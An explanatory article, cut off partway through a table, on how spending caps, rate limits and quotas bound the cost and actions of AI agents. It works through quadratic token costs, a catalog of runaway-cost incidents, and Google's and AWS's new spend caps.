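# Budgets, rate limits and resource caps on AI agents

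## What a cap on an AI agent limits

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. A program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing again, until it stops or is stopped. A cap is a numerical limit on this process. People cap the dollars an agent spends, its calls to the model, its hours of computing, its actions that reach the outside world (such as sending e-mails, making purchases or deleting records), and its tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies meter and bill the use of their models. A cap can cover a single task or a period such as a day or a month. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a proposal for writing such limits into a formal agreement, gives an example for one agent: 100,000 tokens, 50 requests to other software, 10 rounds of the loop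 and $5 of outside cost.

An agent carries on by itself, unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer. In *Budgets*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's Claude models, Avilla (2026) observes that an agent "has no natural stopping point on cost". A research agent can drift into fetching another hundred pages, or a coding agent can retry an unreliable test until morning, without the owner knowing until the bill arrives.

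### One pass of the loop, and what it costs

Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives an example in which a programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The host, the program that runs the loop, sends the model that request along with standing instructions and a description of every available tool. The model responds with a tool call to run the tests. The host runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the second pass, the model calls a tool to read two files. On the third, it calls tools to edit one of those files and rerun the tests. On the fourth, it outputs a message that all three tests now pass and makes no tool call, so the loop ends. Everything from the first model call to the end of the loop is one run.

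Each pass adds several charges to the bill, and input is usually the largest. The model retains nothing between calls, so the host resends the whole conversation each time: the request, instructions, tool descriptions, and every earlier reply and tool result. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, but *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the customer still pays for the old material as input. At the November 2026 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million input tokens cost $4 on Claude Opus 5.5, a model meant for long agent tasks. Tool descriptions alone can add many tokens. Anthropic's standard browser toolset adds about 6,600 to each request, whether or not the model opens the browser on that pass.

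Output, the text that the model writes, costs five times as much per token, or $20 per million on the same model. Many recent models' output includes reasoning tokens, which they produce while working through a problem before replying. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers cannot see these tokens but pay the output price for them, and one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI lists for its model gpt-6.1-sol, 20,000 reasoning tokens cost 20 cents. Developers can cap the total of reasoning and visible tokens on each call, but a call that reaches the cap while the model is still reasoning costs money and returns no text.

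Tool use can also add to the model provider's bill. A command that the host runs on its own machine adds only the tokens in its output. For web search, Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand searches and also charge for the retrieved text. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. Later calls resend whatever enters the conversation.

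Rented computing is billed by time. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container (an isolated machine on which the model's code runs) once an organisation has used up its free monthly hours, and $0.08 for each hour an agent is working on its managed service. OpenAI's containers cost from $0.03 to $1.92 per 20 minutes, depending on memory. An agent with credentials for a company's cloud account can also start servers there, and the company continues to be charged for them after the run has ended.

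### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

Because the history goes out again on every call, a long run costs far more than its length suggests. Let the first prompt be P tokens, and let each tool result add T more. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. Zhang and colleagues, whose subject is denial-of-wallet attacks (attempts to make someone else's agent waste its owner's money), add these up. Total input over N calls is

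N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second grows with the square of that number and soon makes up most of the total. If P = 2,000 and T = 1,500 (somewhat less than an average web page), fifty calls send 100,000 + 1,837,500 tokens, or about 1.94 million. A hundred calls send about 7.6 million, nearly four times as many. If Ye and Tan's example cap of 100,000 tokens covered resent input, this run would exceed it on the eleventh call.

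Providers reduce the cost with prompt caching. They store the processed form of a prompt, and when the next call begins with the same text, they charge a fraction of the input price for that part. On Claude Opus 5.5, writing to the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input, and reading from it costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the ordinary price. The table shows the example's input costs with and without caching, assuming that each call reads all the earlier history from the cache and writes only the newest result.

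| Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.94 million | $7.75 | $0.75 |
| 100 | 7.63 million | $30.50 | $2.25 |
| 200 | 30.25 million | $121.00 | $7.49 |

Caching cuts the cost by more than 90%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. Each token is written to the cache once, so the cost of writing grows in proportion to the number of calls. Every call reads the entire stored history, so the cost of reading grows with the square of that number. Reading starts to cost more than writing after roughly 2 × (write price ÷ read price) calls, or about 50 at these prices, whatever the size of the tool results. A lower read price delays that point but doesn't eliminate it. Beyond it, the cached bill grows more and more like the uncached one. Going from 50 calls to 100 triples the cached bill, and going from 100 to 200 multiplies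 it by 3.3.

Real sessions follow the same curve. In exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic*, the developer of a coding agent breaks down an ordinary session that cost $12.93. Cache reads made up half the cost by the time the history had reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. That is only one session, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Bai and colleagues ran a coding agent on 500 real software problems with eight models, four times each. In their closer analysis of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of the work, from planning to final clean-up, even though an output token costs many times as much as a cached one. On average, the agent tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Input grows quadratically when the full history is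 carried forward and results stay about the same size, although the paper calls this growth "exponential".

exe.dev adds a refinement with a practical edge: the cost of rereading depends on tokens multiplied by calls, so the same material costs less in fewer calls. Some coding agents refuse to pass a large tool result to the model. exe.dev thinks this a mistake, since the model will then read the whole file anyway, in five calls where one would do. A cap on the size of each result can therefore raise the bill it was meant to lower.

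The formula does not hold in every case. If a slow tool or a human approval takes longer than the cache's five-minute lifetime, the next call has to write the whole history to the cache again. On the 100th call of the example, that costs 75 cents instead of about 4. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, costs five times as much per token on any request whose prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which happens on the 67th call in the example. Shortening the history can lower the cost. Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation nears the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. The cost per call then drops before climbing again, so over a very long run the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls, though each call remains expensive. With a window of a million tokens, the example would near that limit only after about 660 calls.

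### Kinds of limit

What happens when a run reaches the number depends on the kind of limit.

A *hard cap* is a limit at which something outside the model blocks further spending or action. Anthropic's *Session budgets* are an example. A developer sets a dollar amount for one session on the company's managed service, and the platform stops issuing model requests once the running total reaches it. A request already under way finishes, so a session with a 50-cent cap can end at 53 cents, an *overshoot* of 3 cents. A host can prevent most overshoot with a *reservation*, setting aside the largest possible cost of a call before making it. Docker's *Budget* offers similar caps on money, tokens or working time for agents that run on Docker's software, and each applies only if the developer sets it.

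An *advisory budget* is a limit that the developer tells the model about but nothing enforces. Anthropic's *Task budgets* give the model a running countdown of tokens so that it can pace its work and wrap up in time. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The countdown includes each token only once, when it first appears, while the bill includes it again each time it is resent. The 100 calls in the example would use about 150,000 tokens of a task budget while the owner paid for 7.6 million tokens of input, so a figure copied from one setting to the other would be wrong by a factor of about fifty.

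An *alert-only budget* sends a message when spending crosses a threshold but doesn't stop anything. Google Cloud's *Get started with the Cloud Billing Budget API* describes its ordinary budgets this way. A customer sets a target, and Google notifies the people concerned if spending goes off track. 武井 confirms in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a post for the Google Cloud reseller G-gen, that these budgets cannot halt spending. Since July 2026, Google has also offered the similarly named spend cap budget, a hard cap in public preview. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that it pauses the chosen services once their estimated cost exceeds the budget.

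A *rate limit* is a ceiling on requests or tokens per unit of time. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists three for each customer organisation: requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A request that exceeds any of them returns an error and a time to wait. A rate limit controls the speed of use but not the total, so an agent that stays just under it can keep using tokens all night.

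A *quota* is a limit on how much of a resource an account may hold or use. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, every account belongs to a tier with its own maximum spend. Customers can set a lower limit for themselves but cannot raise it above that maximum.

### The payer and everyone else

People cap agents for two reasons, and a single cap rarely serves both. One is to protect whoever pays. The other is to limit what the agent can do to others, such as how many strangers it e-mails, how many records it changes or how many orders it places.

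A dollar cap only loosely limits an agent's actions. Anthropic's session budget adds up tokens, web searches and running time, so it counts a message to a thousand customers only as the few tokens the model uses to request it. The number of steps a dollar buys also depends on prices. In the example, counting input alone, $5 pays for 40 calls without caching and about 160 with it. On the older Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens, the same $5 runs out on the 21st uncached call. A company that set a $5 cap for Opus 4.1, then moved to Opus 5.5 and turned on caching, would let its agent take about eight times as many steps under the same cap. Each step can also include several actions, because a model can request several tool calls in one reply.

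A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit the bill either. An agent limited to ten e-mails can send none and still make two hundred calls over a growing history, which would cost $121 without caching. Most limits built into developers' tools apply to rounds or running time instead. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build hosts, and found that all eight had a maximum number of rounds and a timeout, but none had a budget in money. A limit of 50 rounds ends an endless loop, but those rounds might cost 75 cents or $7.75, and the agent might send no e-mails or several hundred. An operator who worries about both the bill and the e-mails has to set a limit on each.

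## How agents run up costs nobody intended

Developers whose agents overspend often complain in public bug trackers. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects these complaints into a catalog of 63 confirmed incidents and 47 supporting entries from 21 projects, most of them open-source kits for building agents. The largest loss, which dominates the catalog's dollar total, is about $2,150 spent unintentionally by one user of Danswer, a tool for searching a company's documents. A hard cap on the user's account would have stopped the spending whatever its cause, but it would also have shut the tool off until someone raised the cap.

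### How Khan found and sorted the cases

Khan looked at agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars (users' marks of approval) in January 2026. Each project also had to offer a budget setting or have a bug report whose title mentioned a cost overrun. Khan then searched the reports for words such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each gave a dollar loss or an inflated token count, described a specific fault, or led the project's maintainers to admit a problem. Of the 110, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which users reported actual overruns. In another 28, a maintainer conceded that a budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline.

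A second person, who had not seen the original labels, coded the material again. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%. Since two people choosing at random would also agree some of the time, Khan reports Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the effect of chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance alone would produce about 35% agreement here, so κ = (0.894 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65 = 0.837, which is high. But this supports Khan's count of 63 confirmed incidents only indirectly. The raters chose between four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request and maintainer's statement. 82 rows are bugs by those labels, and Khan arrived at the 63 through a separate grouping.

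Khan also sorted all 110 rows by mechanism.

| Mechanism | What drives up the cost | Rows | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | The agent or host repeats a failing step | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of cost | Usage figures are missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | Prompts swell | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | Stored data swells | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget setting | The software has no cap on total spending, or a faulty one | 12 | 6 |
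| Fan-out | Several sub-agents spend at the same time | 11 | 6 |
| Ignored settings | The software drops an option without warning | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | A file turns into a huge prompt | 6 | 2 |

Agreement between the raters on this question was only 0.44 (kappa). They reliably recognised poor visibility (0.78) and media (0.65), but the other categories overlap. In one report, a user tried to turn off retries after a timeout and the software ignored the setting, so the report fits both the retry loop and ignored setting categories. Khan's main example of a retry loop, a failure in the agent kit LangGraph, also appears in the paper as a case of a missing budget setting. The table is a fair guide to what can go wrong, but I would not put weight on the difference between 13 rows and 11.

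Readers also can't estimate from the catalog how often agents overspend, because Khan picked projects that already showed signs of budget trouble, searched them for more, and had no count of the runs that went well. The catalog omits closed products such as the coding tool Cursor and anything that companies kept private. It does establish that the same faults recur in software that different teams wrote independently. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget trouble, read 186 of their bug reports, and found similar cases in 12 projects, although only one person classified that sample. The catalog has 52 rows from 2025 and 25 from 2024, but many more people were building agents in 2025.

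### Loops

Khan rebuilt the LangGraph failure, in which an agent keeps repeating a step after an error, and ran it 30 times under each of five common controls with a target of two cents. Three controls limited the number of rounds, and two checked spending after each call. Every run went over two cents. In a similar test with a target of about half a cent, the worst round limit let spending reach 14 times the target, because a round costs more when the model writes more. Reserving money before each call kept all 30 runs under two cents. Those runs were nearly identical, since Khan had set the model to vary its output as little as possible, but reservations also kept spending within the limit in 160 runs with more variation. However, reservations tie up money. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what calls actually cost, so a host using it will refuse some calls it could have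 afforded.

Some loops involve compaction, the replacement of old messages with a summary. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days on such a loop. A cap of $20 a day would have limited the loss to about $80, but it would also have cut the user off on any day when legitimate work cost more. The developers fixed the bug within two days of the report, and several other projects in the catalog fixed theirs as quickly. But Khan found no case in which anyone caught an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

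OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had the same trouble. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking for a relatively small change. Codex announced what it would fix, compacted the conversation, announced much the same fixes again, and repeated this overnight. The loop used up the user's whole weekly quota. The quota limited the loss, but the user had nothing left for the rest of the week's work.

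A limit on the number of compactions would suit this fault better than a spending limit. Claude Code has a narrow version, which according to Anthropic makes it give up when a file or tool result refills the window immediately after compaction several times in a row. The user then has to ask for the file in smaller pieces. That check might have missed the Codex loop, since the agent did some work between compactions. A limit on total compactions would have ended the loop, and figures from SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses coding sessions, suggest that a generous limit would rarely interrupt normal work. Of 2,739 Codex sessions, 477 included any compaction, and 99% of those had 37 or fewer. A cap of 37 would have interrupted about five sessions, some of which may also have been loops.

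### Single calls, bad figures and sub-agents

An agent can also overspend without looping. Mastra, another agent kit, uses a second model to observe the agent's work, and in one report a single call to that observer reached 2 million tokens. That would cost $8 at Claude Opus 5.5's input price. A limit on rounds would not have helped, because the overspending happened within one round. A cap on the size of each prompt would have worked, but the host then has to handle prompts that exceed it. Truncating them can make the agent go wrong without anyone noticing, and a maintainer of the kit smolagents rejected truncation because it "would introduce silent errors". Refusing the call is safer, but the task then fails.

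The same cap would catch the catalog's best example of a media fault, in which a program using LangChain, a kit from the makers of LangGraph, pasted an image into the prompt as encoded text. That one picture took up 254,201 tokens, 31 times the model's limit. The report's title describes a context-length error, so that limit had served as the cap. A model with a million-token window would accept the prompt, and at Opus 5.5's price the picture would add about a dollar to every uncached call that resent it.

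Any spending cap depends on accurate usage figures. Khan lists four reports from Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit, in which these figures were missing or wrong. One problem was that the software silently dropped a setting to turn reasoning off. A cap on output tokens would have limited the resulting cost, at the risk of some empty replies. Khan also simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the true usage. Even with reservations, 666 went over their cap, by an average of 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, all 1,000 went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the host's total with the true bill every three calls reduced that average to 23%, but a host can only do this if the provider supplies correct billing data that quickly.

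Pydantic AI also has a case of the opposite error, in which the budget is too low for the task. A multi-agent example in its documentation fails because it hits its own default token limit. The limit works and prevents a large bill, but it stops the run before the task is done.

When an agent fans work out to several sub-agents at once, they can overspend a shared budget even if every cost figure is correct. Khan showed this with three sub-agents sharing a budget of 0.06 cents, each about to make a call costing 0.023 cents. Each one checked the budget, found it unspent, and went ahead. Together they spent 0.069 cents, and the same thing happened in all 30 trials. The fix is to make each sub-agent check the budget and reserve its share in one step that the others cannot interrupt. Khan's corrected version never overspent, but it let only one of the three sub-agents run, because each reservation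 was larger than the real cost and the budget could not fit a second. Another version divided the budget in advance, and all three could run once Khan raised the total to 0.1 cents.

### The ledger agent

The best-known large bill comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) describes the case in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked a blank, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more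 than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved.

Those figures work out to more than four calls a second, at around $3.30 each. That seems too fast for one loop that waits for a model's replies, so my guess is that many of the calls ran at once or went to paid services other than the model.

A hard cap of $100 on the run, checked before each call, would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds at the average speed. But it would have interrupted the reconciliation, possibly with some corrections made and others not, and a cap that low would also stop a large but healthy batch. I think a limit on attempts per record would work better. After three failed tries, costing about $10, the host could have set the one bad record aside for a person to check and moved on to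 the next.

Slower controls would have helped much less. Costs were rising by more than $800 a minute, so an employee who took ten minutes to act on an alert would have let them grow by over $8,000. A monthly cap that waits for billing data cannot stop a runaway agent in time. On Amazon's cloud, InfoQ (2026) reports, a call shows up in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. A cap that adds up costs as calls happen could stop one, although Microsoft argues in an article on controlling the cost of agents that no monthly cap can, because the total becomes known only after the run has finished. But if that cap is large enough for a whole department, one bad run could still spend the month's budget.

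None of these spending limits properly addresses the disrupted transactions. An agent that can write to a database can damage it in thirty calls. Churchill proposes letting the agent only suggest corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply. That would have protected the accounts but barely reduced the bill, and it slows every routine correction.

### Accidental and chosen spending

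The ledger bill was plainly an accident, as were two others that InfoQ covers, one from a stolen key and one from an agent that scanned the hobbyist network DN42. It is harder to tell whether a company's total bill is an accident. In Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (June 2026), Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data-software company Databricks, describes customers whose AI bills accidentally rose from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars a month. Wendell also reports having "definitely seen mistakes that are in the millions". Databricks was launching a product to cap such bills, so Wendell had a reason to stress the problem. The account also doesn't identify the customers or separate agents from other uses of AI.

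A bill of that size can come from ordinary use, without a runaway agent. If 10,000 employees each start ten $5 tasks on each of 20 working days, the company owes $10 million, even though every run stayed within a $5 cap. Nobody decided on the total, and only a limit per person or for the whole company would catch it. A monthly limit of $500 per person would halve this bill, but employees using agents at that rate would have to stop halfway through the month, including those whose work was worth the money. A company-wide cap would let some employees spend more than others, but everyone would have to stop once it was reached.

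Other companies spend heavily on purpose. According to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026), the network-equipment maker Cisco gave a single engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years. A cap set for an ordinary engineer would block work that Cisco has decided to buy. But an agent on that project can still get stuck in a loop on a bad file, which Cisco presumably did not mean to pay for. A limit on each run would contain the loop without limiting the project, but the engineer would occasionally have to restart a long task that had been going well.

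## Choosing between an alert and a hard stop

The trade-off between runaway bills and interrupted work existed before AI agents. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006, and for most of the time since, the large cloud providers offered only alerts.

### Why cloud budgets only sent e-mails

A cloud provider calculates a bill from many usage readings, such as database reads and writes, server hours and language model tokens. It has to gather these readings, match each one to a customer and a price, and subtract any discounts. At Google Cloud, the finished figures usually reach the customer's reports within a day but sometimes take longer. An alert based on these figures arrives after the money has been spent. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum by a relative of the owners of a small Brazilian tyre shop, describes a $14,000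 bill that followed an attack on the account. An automated warning came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear.

Slow data can only be part of the explanation, since a late stop still saves more money than a late e-mail. Providers also had reason to fear hard stops, because one account often holds a company's website, customer database and files, and switching them all off could do more harm than the bill. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns customers that reaching a spending limit is "a disruptive experience".

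Google left it to customers to build their own shut-off. eWeek's *Google Cloud Budget Notification Feature Helps Customers Limit Costs* describes how an administrator could use budget notices to stop some servers as a project neared its budget, while leaving storage running. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes a cruder method that many customers used, a small program that received the notice and disconnected the whole project from its billing account. The program relied on billing data that lagged hours behind a spike, and disconnecting the project took down all its databases and stored files along with the runaway service.

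AWS published a ready-made tool of this kind in September 2024. It sends an e-mail at 80% of the budget and, by default, another reminder at 90%. It shuts down a resource at 90% only if the owner has labeled that resource "Stop" or "Terminate" in advance. The tool covers rented servers, one family of databases, some machine-learning machines and search clusters, though it can only delete a search cluster, not stop one. It cannot halt an agent's calls to a language model.

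### Two bills

In March 2020, a startup called Milkie Way was testing a new product on Google's Cloud Run, which runs a customer's code on as many machines as demand requires, with Google's Firebase as the database. According to besthub.dev, its founder, Sudeep Chauhan, had set a budget of $7 and assumed that the service could not exceed it. The tests cost $72,000, and the next day an email arrived about an automatic upgrade of the Firebase account. In *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, Chauhan writes that the company came close to bankruptcy before launching its first product.

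That averages $600 a minute over two hours, so the tests would have used up the $7 in less than a second. No one could have responded to an alert in time to keep the bill near $7. Someone who responded within ten minutes could still have saved about $66,000, but only if the alert had come immediately.

The second bill came from a theft. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a paid service at the key owner's expense. Between February 11 and 12, 2026, according to dev.ua's *Stolen Gemini API key turned $180 account into $82,000*, someone obtained a key belonging to a Mexican firm of three developers that normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the thief spent $82,314.44 in 48 hours, mostly on generating images and text. That is about $1,700 an hour, and the total would have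 paid for 38 years of the firm's normal use.

The developer who made the case public asked why Google had no guardrail against such a jump, like a freeze until someone reviewed the account. Google's tools at the time included budget alerts and request quotas, but the developer also wanted a spending cap for each service. A Google representative indicated at first that the charges would probably stand. Google cited its "Shared Responsibility Model", under which customers are responsible for protecting their keys, among other things, but some Reddit users blamed Google for changing its rules on whether such keys were secret. According to dev.ua, Google refused to review the amount before payment. The developer reported the theft to the FBI and hoped for a goodwill credit. Neither outlet reports a final outcome.

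Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen access to models, and victims who were billed hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Google's spend caps

Google began offering a hard stop in March 2026, a month after the theft. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes a monthly dollar limit for each project that uses Gemini through AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Spending stops about ten minutes after a project reaches its limit, and the customer pays for whatever the project spends in the meantime. At the thief's average rate, that delay would have added $286, so a $500 cap would have kept the bill to about $800 instead of $82,314.

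In July, Google extended the idea to its wider cloud. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced spend caps that act within minutes for AI services. Google traded accuracy for this speed, since the estimates that trigger a cap use list prices and ignore discounts and credits. A customer with a 20% discount would hit a $500 cap after about $400 of real charges. For services without a fast estimate, the cap has to wait for the ordinary billing data.

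Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Google lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, its platform for building agents, Cloud Run, and Cloud Run functions, which run small pieces of code on demand. (Aleinikov counts six, adding two Firebase products.) Gupta writes in *Introducing Spend Caps* that an earlier private test also included Maps. An agent that calls Gemini, runs on Cloud Run and searches a BigQuery database would need two caps, and its database searches would still be uncapped. Rented servers can't be capped either, so a cap on the Gemini API would not limit what an agent spent by starting a hundred of them.

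A cap on Cloud Run would also have only partly limited the cost of the Milkie Way tests, because it counts Cloud Run's charges but not those of the Firebase database. Pausing Cloud Run would have stopped the code that was using the database, but only once Cloud Run's charges reached the cap. Even a cap on the combined bill would have let through another $6,000 if it took ten minutes to act.

The pause applies to the capped service throughout the project, but Google deletes nothing and doesn't pause other services. If a company's experimental agent and its customer chatbot both use Gemini in one project, the agent's overspending will stop the chatbot too. Giving the agent its own project avoids this.

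When a spend cap is reached, requests already under way still run to completion at the customer's expense, which could matter for long jobs. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student describes training a model on Google's platform overnight as a birthday surprise. The student expected to pay $150 to $200 and set a £5 budget alert, but the bill was £11,550. If Google treats a training job as a request already under way, a spend cap would have let all four hours run.

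Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, and Aleinikov suggests 80 to 90% of that amount. A percentage is a poor way to set the margin, because the overshoot depends on how fast the money is spent. On a $500 limit, a 20% margin is $100, which the Gemini thief would have used up in three and a half minutes. Multiplying the fastest plausible spending per minute by the expected delay gives a safer margin.

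One customer's experience suggests how large the overshoot can be. In The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, a developer recalls a $3,000 charge in March and a $5,000 charge five minutes later. The total reached $10,138 before the developer shut the service off, even though the developer reported having spending caps in place. Google at first refused a refund. If the caps were set correctly, a ten-minute delay could explain much of the overrun.

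Google Cloud's spend caps left preview in November 2026. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists two main changes. Companies can now create caps through an API instead of one at a time by hand, and a blocked service resumes automatically at the start of the next month. In July, a service stayed blocked until someone lifted the block.

The automatic return helps a legitimate service whose owner is away, but it weakens the cap against a problem that nobody has fixed. If a thief with a stolen key reaches a $500 cap on March 30 and the owner doesn't cancel the key, the thief can spend another $500 from April 1. If an employee instead lifts the cap by hand to get a service running again, the cap won't stop spending again until the first of the next month unless the owner also raises the amount.

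### AWS's spend limits

AWS announced its own version on September 16, 2026. It stops much more than Google's does, because reaching a project's limit stops everything in that project, which in AWS's new arrangement contains a whole AWS account. Heaton (2026) pointed out in *A billing alert is not a spending limit* that AWS was still releasing the feature to a limited number of customers on October 12.

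The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's cautious estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. AWS bases the estimate on spending so far that month and on the resources that are running. If the previous month's spending was high, that amount becomes the minimum. This makes ordinary variation unlikely to shut a project down, but after a runaway bill, the lowest limit available may be about as large as that bill. Stopping resources before setting the limit lowers the part of the estimate that depends on what is running.

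AWS sends warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and also when it expects the project to reach the limit within ten days. The owner can add three controls that take effect before the date AWS expects the project to reach the limit. About seven days before that date, AWS blocks new resources from starting. About five days before, it pauses idle resources, such as a server that has used less than 5% of its processor capacity and had almost no network traffic for two weeks. About four days before, it pauses whatever is costing the most.

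These steps suit a bill that climbs gradually. A project that spends $50 a day against a $1,000 limit would reach the first control on day 13, with $650 spent and a week left to investigate. If an agent or a thief then began spending at the rate of the Gemini theft, the remaining $350 would last 12 minutes. AWS suggests that pausing the most expensive resources may help with a sudden spike, but doesn't say how quickly it would detect one. AWS's billing data lags by a day, so customers should not count on a stop within minutes.

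A "pause" can also involve drastic actions. The table shows what AWS does to several kinds of resource when it pauses the most expensive ones.

| Resource | What AWS does | What the owner faces afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server (EC2) | Copies its disks, then terminates it | Has to start a new server from the copies; the old one's fixed internet address is gone |
| Database (RDS) | Stops it | Still pays for storage; AWS restarts it after seven days, then stops it again if the limit is still at risk |
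| Code run on demand (Lambda) | Disconnects the events that start it | Has to reconnect them; the code is intact |
| Capacity booked for a model (Bedrock) | Deletes the booking | Loses the weights of any custom model that used it |

If AWS deletes a custom model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the owner has to train it again from the original data. That could cost more than the overspending that triggered the deletion. An owner with a custom model should probably leave this control off or keep the model in its own project.

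If spending reaches the limit, AWS stops the project but keeps its data. The owner can reactivate the project by raising the limit, but may have to restart some resources by hand. If the owner takes no action for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. A company with staff watching the account is unlikely to miss that deadline, but a student who sets up a project for one course and returns to it the next year could lose everything in it.

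### The case for a stop by default

Google and AWS both leave customers to set their own hard limits. Willison (2026), a software developer, argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every service that charges by use should have a hard cap by default. He observes that agents have made it much easier to start programs that cost money, including for people who don't know what those programs might cost. An owner who is asleep can't act on a warning sent at midnight. Willison would let customers remove the cap, but only if they tick a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for the charges.

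The two smaller customers in this history support the argument for making hard caps the default. Chauhan set a budget of $7 and the student set one of £5, but neither budget stopped any spending. If the budgets had been hard caps by default, both bills would probably have been far smaller, although billing delays would still have allowed some overspending.

Businesses object that a hard stop can cost more than the bill it prevents. A shop whose checkout depends on a model loses sales while the model is unavailable, and some customers will not come back. Willison responds that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This expectation is not based on a survey, and it is more plausible for a hobbyist than for a large shop on its busiest day.

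A little arithmetic helps to separate the cases. Suppose that spending crosses the threshold and nobody responds for t hours. Let r be the money a fault wastes each hour, d the money the business loses each hour that the service is down, and q the share of crossings that come from faults and not from real demand. An alert then costs q × r × t on average. A stop costs d × t, because it takes the service down whatever the cause. The response time appears in both and drops out, so a stop is cheaper when

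q × r > d

For the Mexican firm, r was about $1,700 an hour. Even if only one crossing in ten came from a theft like that one, a stop would have been cheaper unless losing Gemini cost the firm more than $170 an hour. For a shop that takes $20,000 an hour through its checkout, an alert would be better against the same thief. The formula assumes losses grow steadily with time, so it doesn't cover deleted data or a bill large enough to bankrupt the customer. It also ignores refunds.

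The owner cannot do much about r or d but can change q by moving the threshold. If the threshold is just above last month's bill, most crossings will come from busy weeks. If it is five times the bill for the busiest month on record, nearly all will come from faults. A business that cannot tolerate mistaken shutdowns can therefore set an alert at the lower level and a hard stop at the higher one, and still avoid the worst bills.

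Experiments, student projects and personal agents should have a hard stop at an amount the owner can afford to lose. AWS designed its limits mainly for this kind of work, and a project-wide stop does little harm when the project contains nothing else. Agents that do a company's internal work overnight should usually have a hard stop too, because a late report rarely does as much harm as a runaway loop. The host then has to deal with any work the agent left half finished.

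A service that customers depend on needs alerts near its normal spending and a stop far above it. Google's cap suits such a service better than AWS's because it blocks only the service that is overspending. Databases, stored files and custom models should have alerts only, because their costs tend to build up slowly enough for a person to respond, and stopping them either leaves the storage charges running or destroys something the owner wanted to keep.

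## Choosing what to count, and why small steps add up

To set an alert or a hard stop, an owner has to decide what to count, over what period, and whose actions to add together. A poor choice on any of these can keep the count low while the agent does a lot of damage.

### What each unit misses

Operators need several limits because every unit leaves something uncounted. In the agreements that Ye and Tan propose, a run ends as soon as it uses up any one of its several limits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, describes separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change.

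| Unit | What it limits well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The owner's bill | Harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as deleting a folder |
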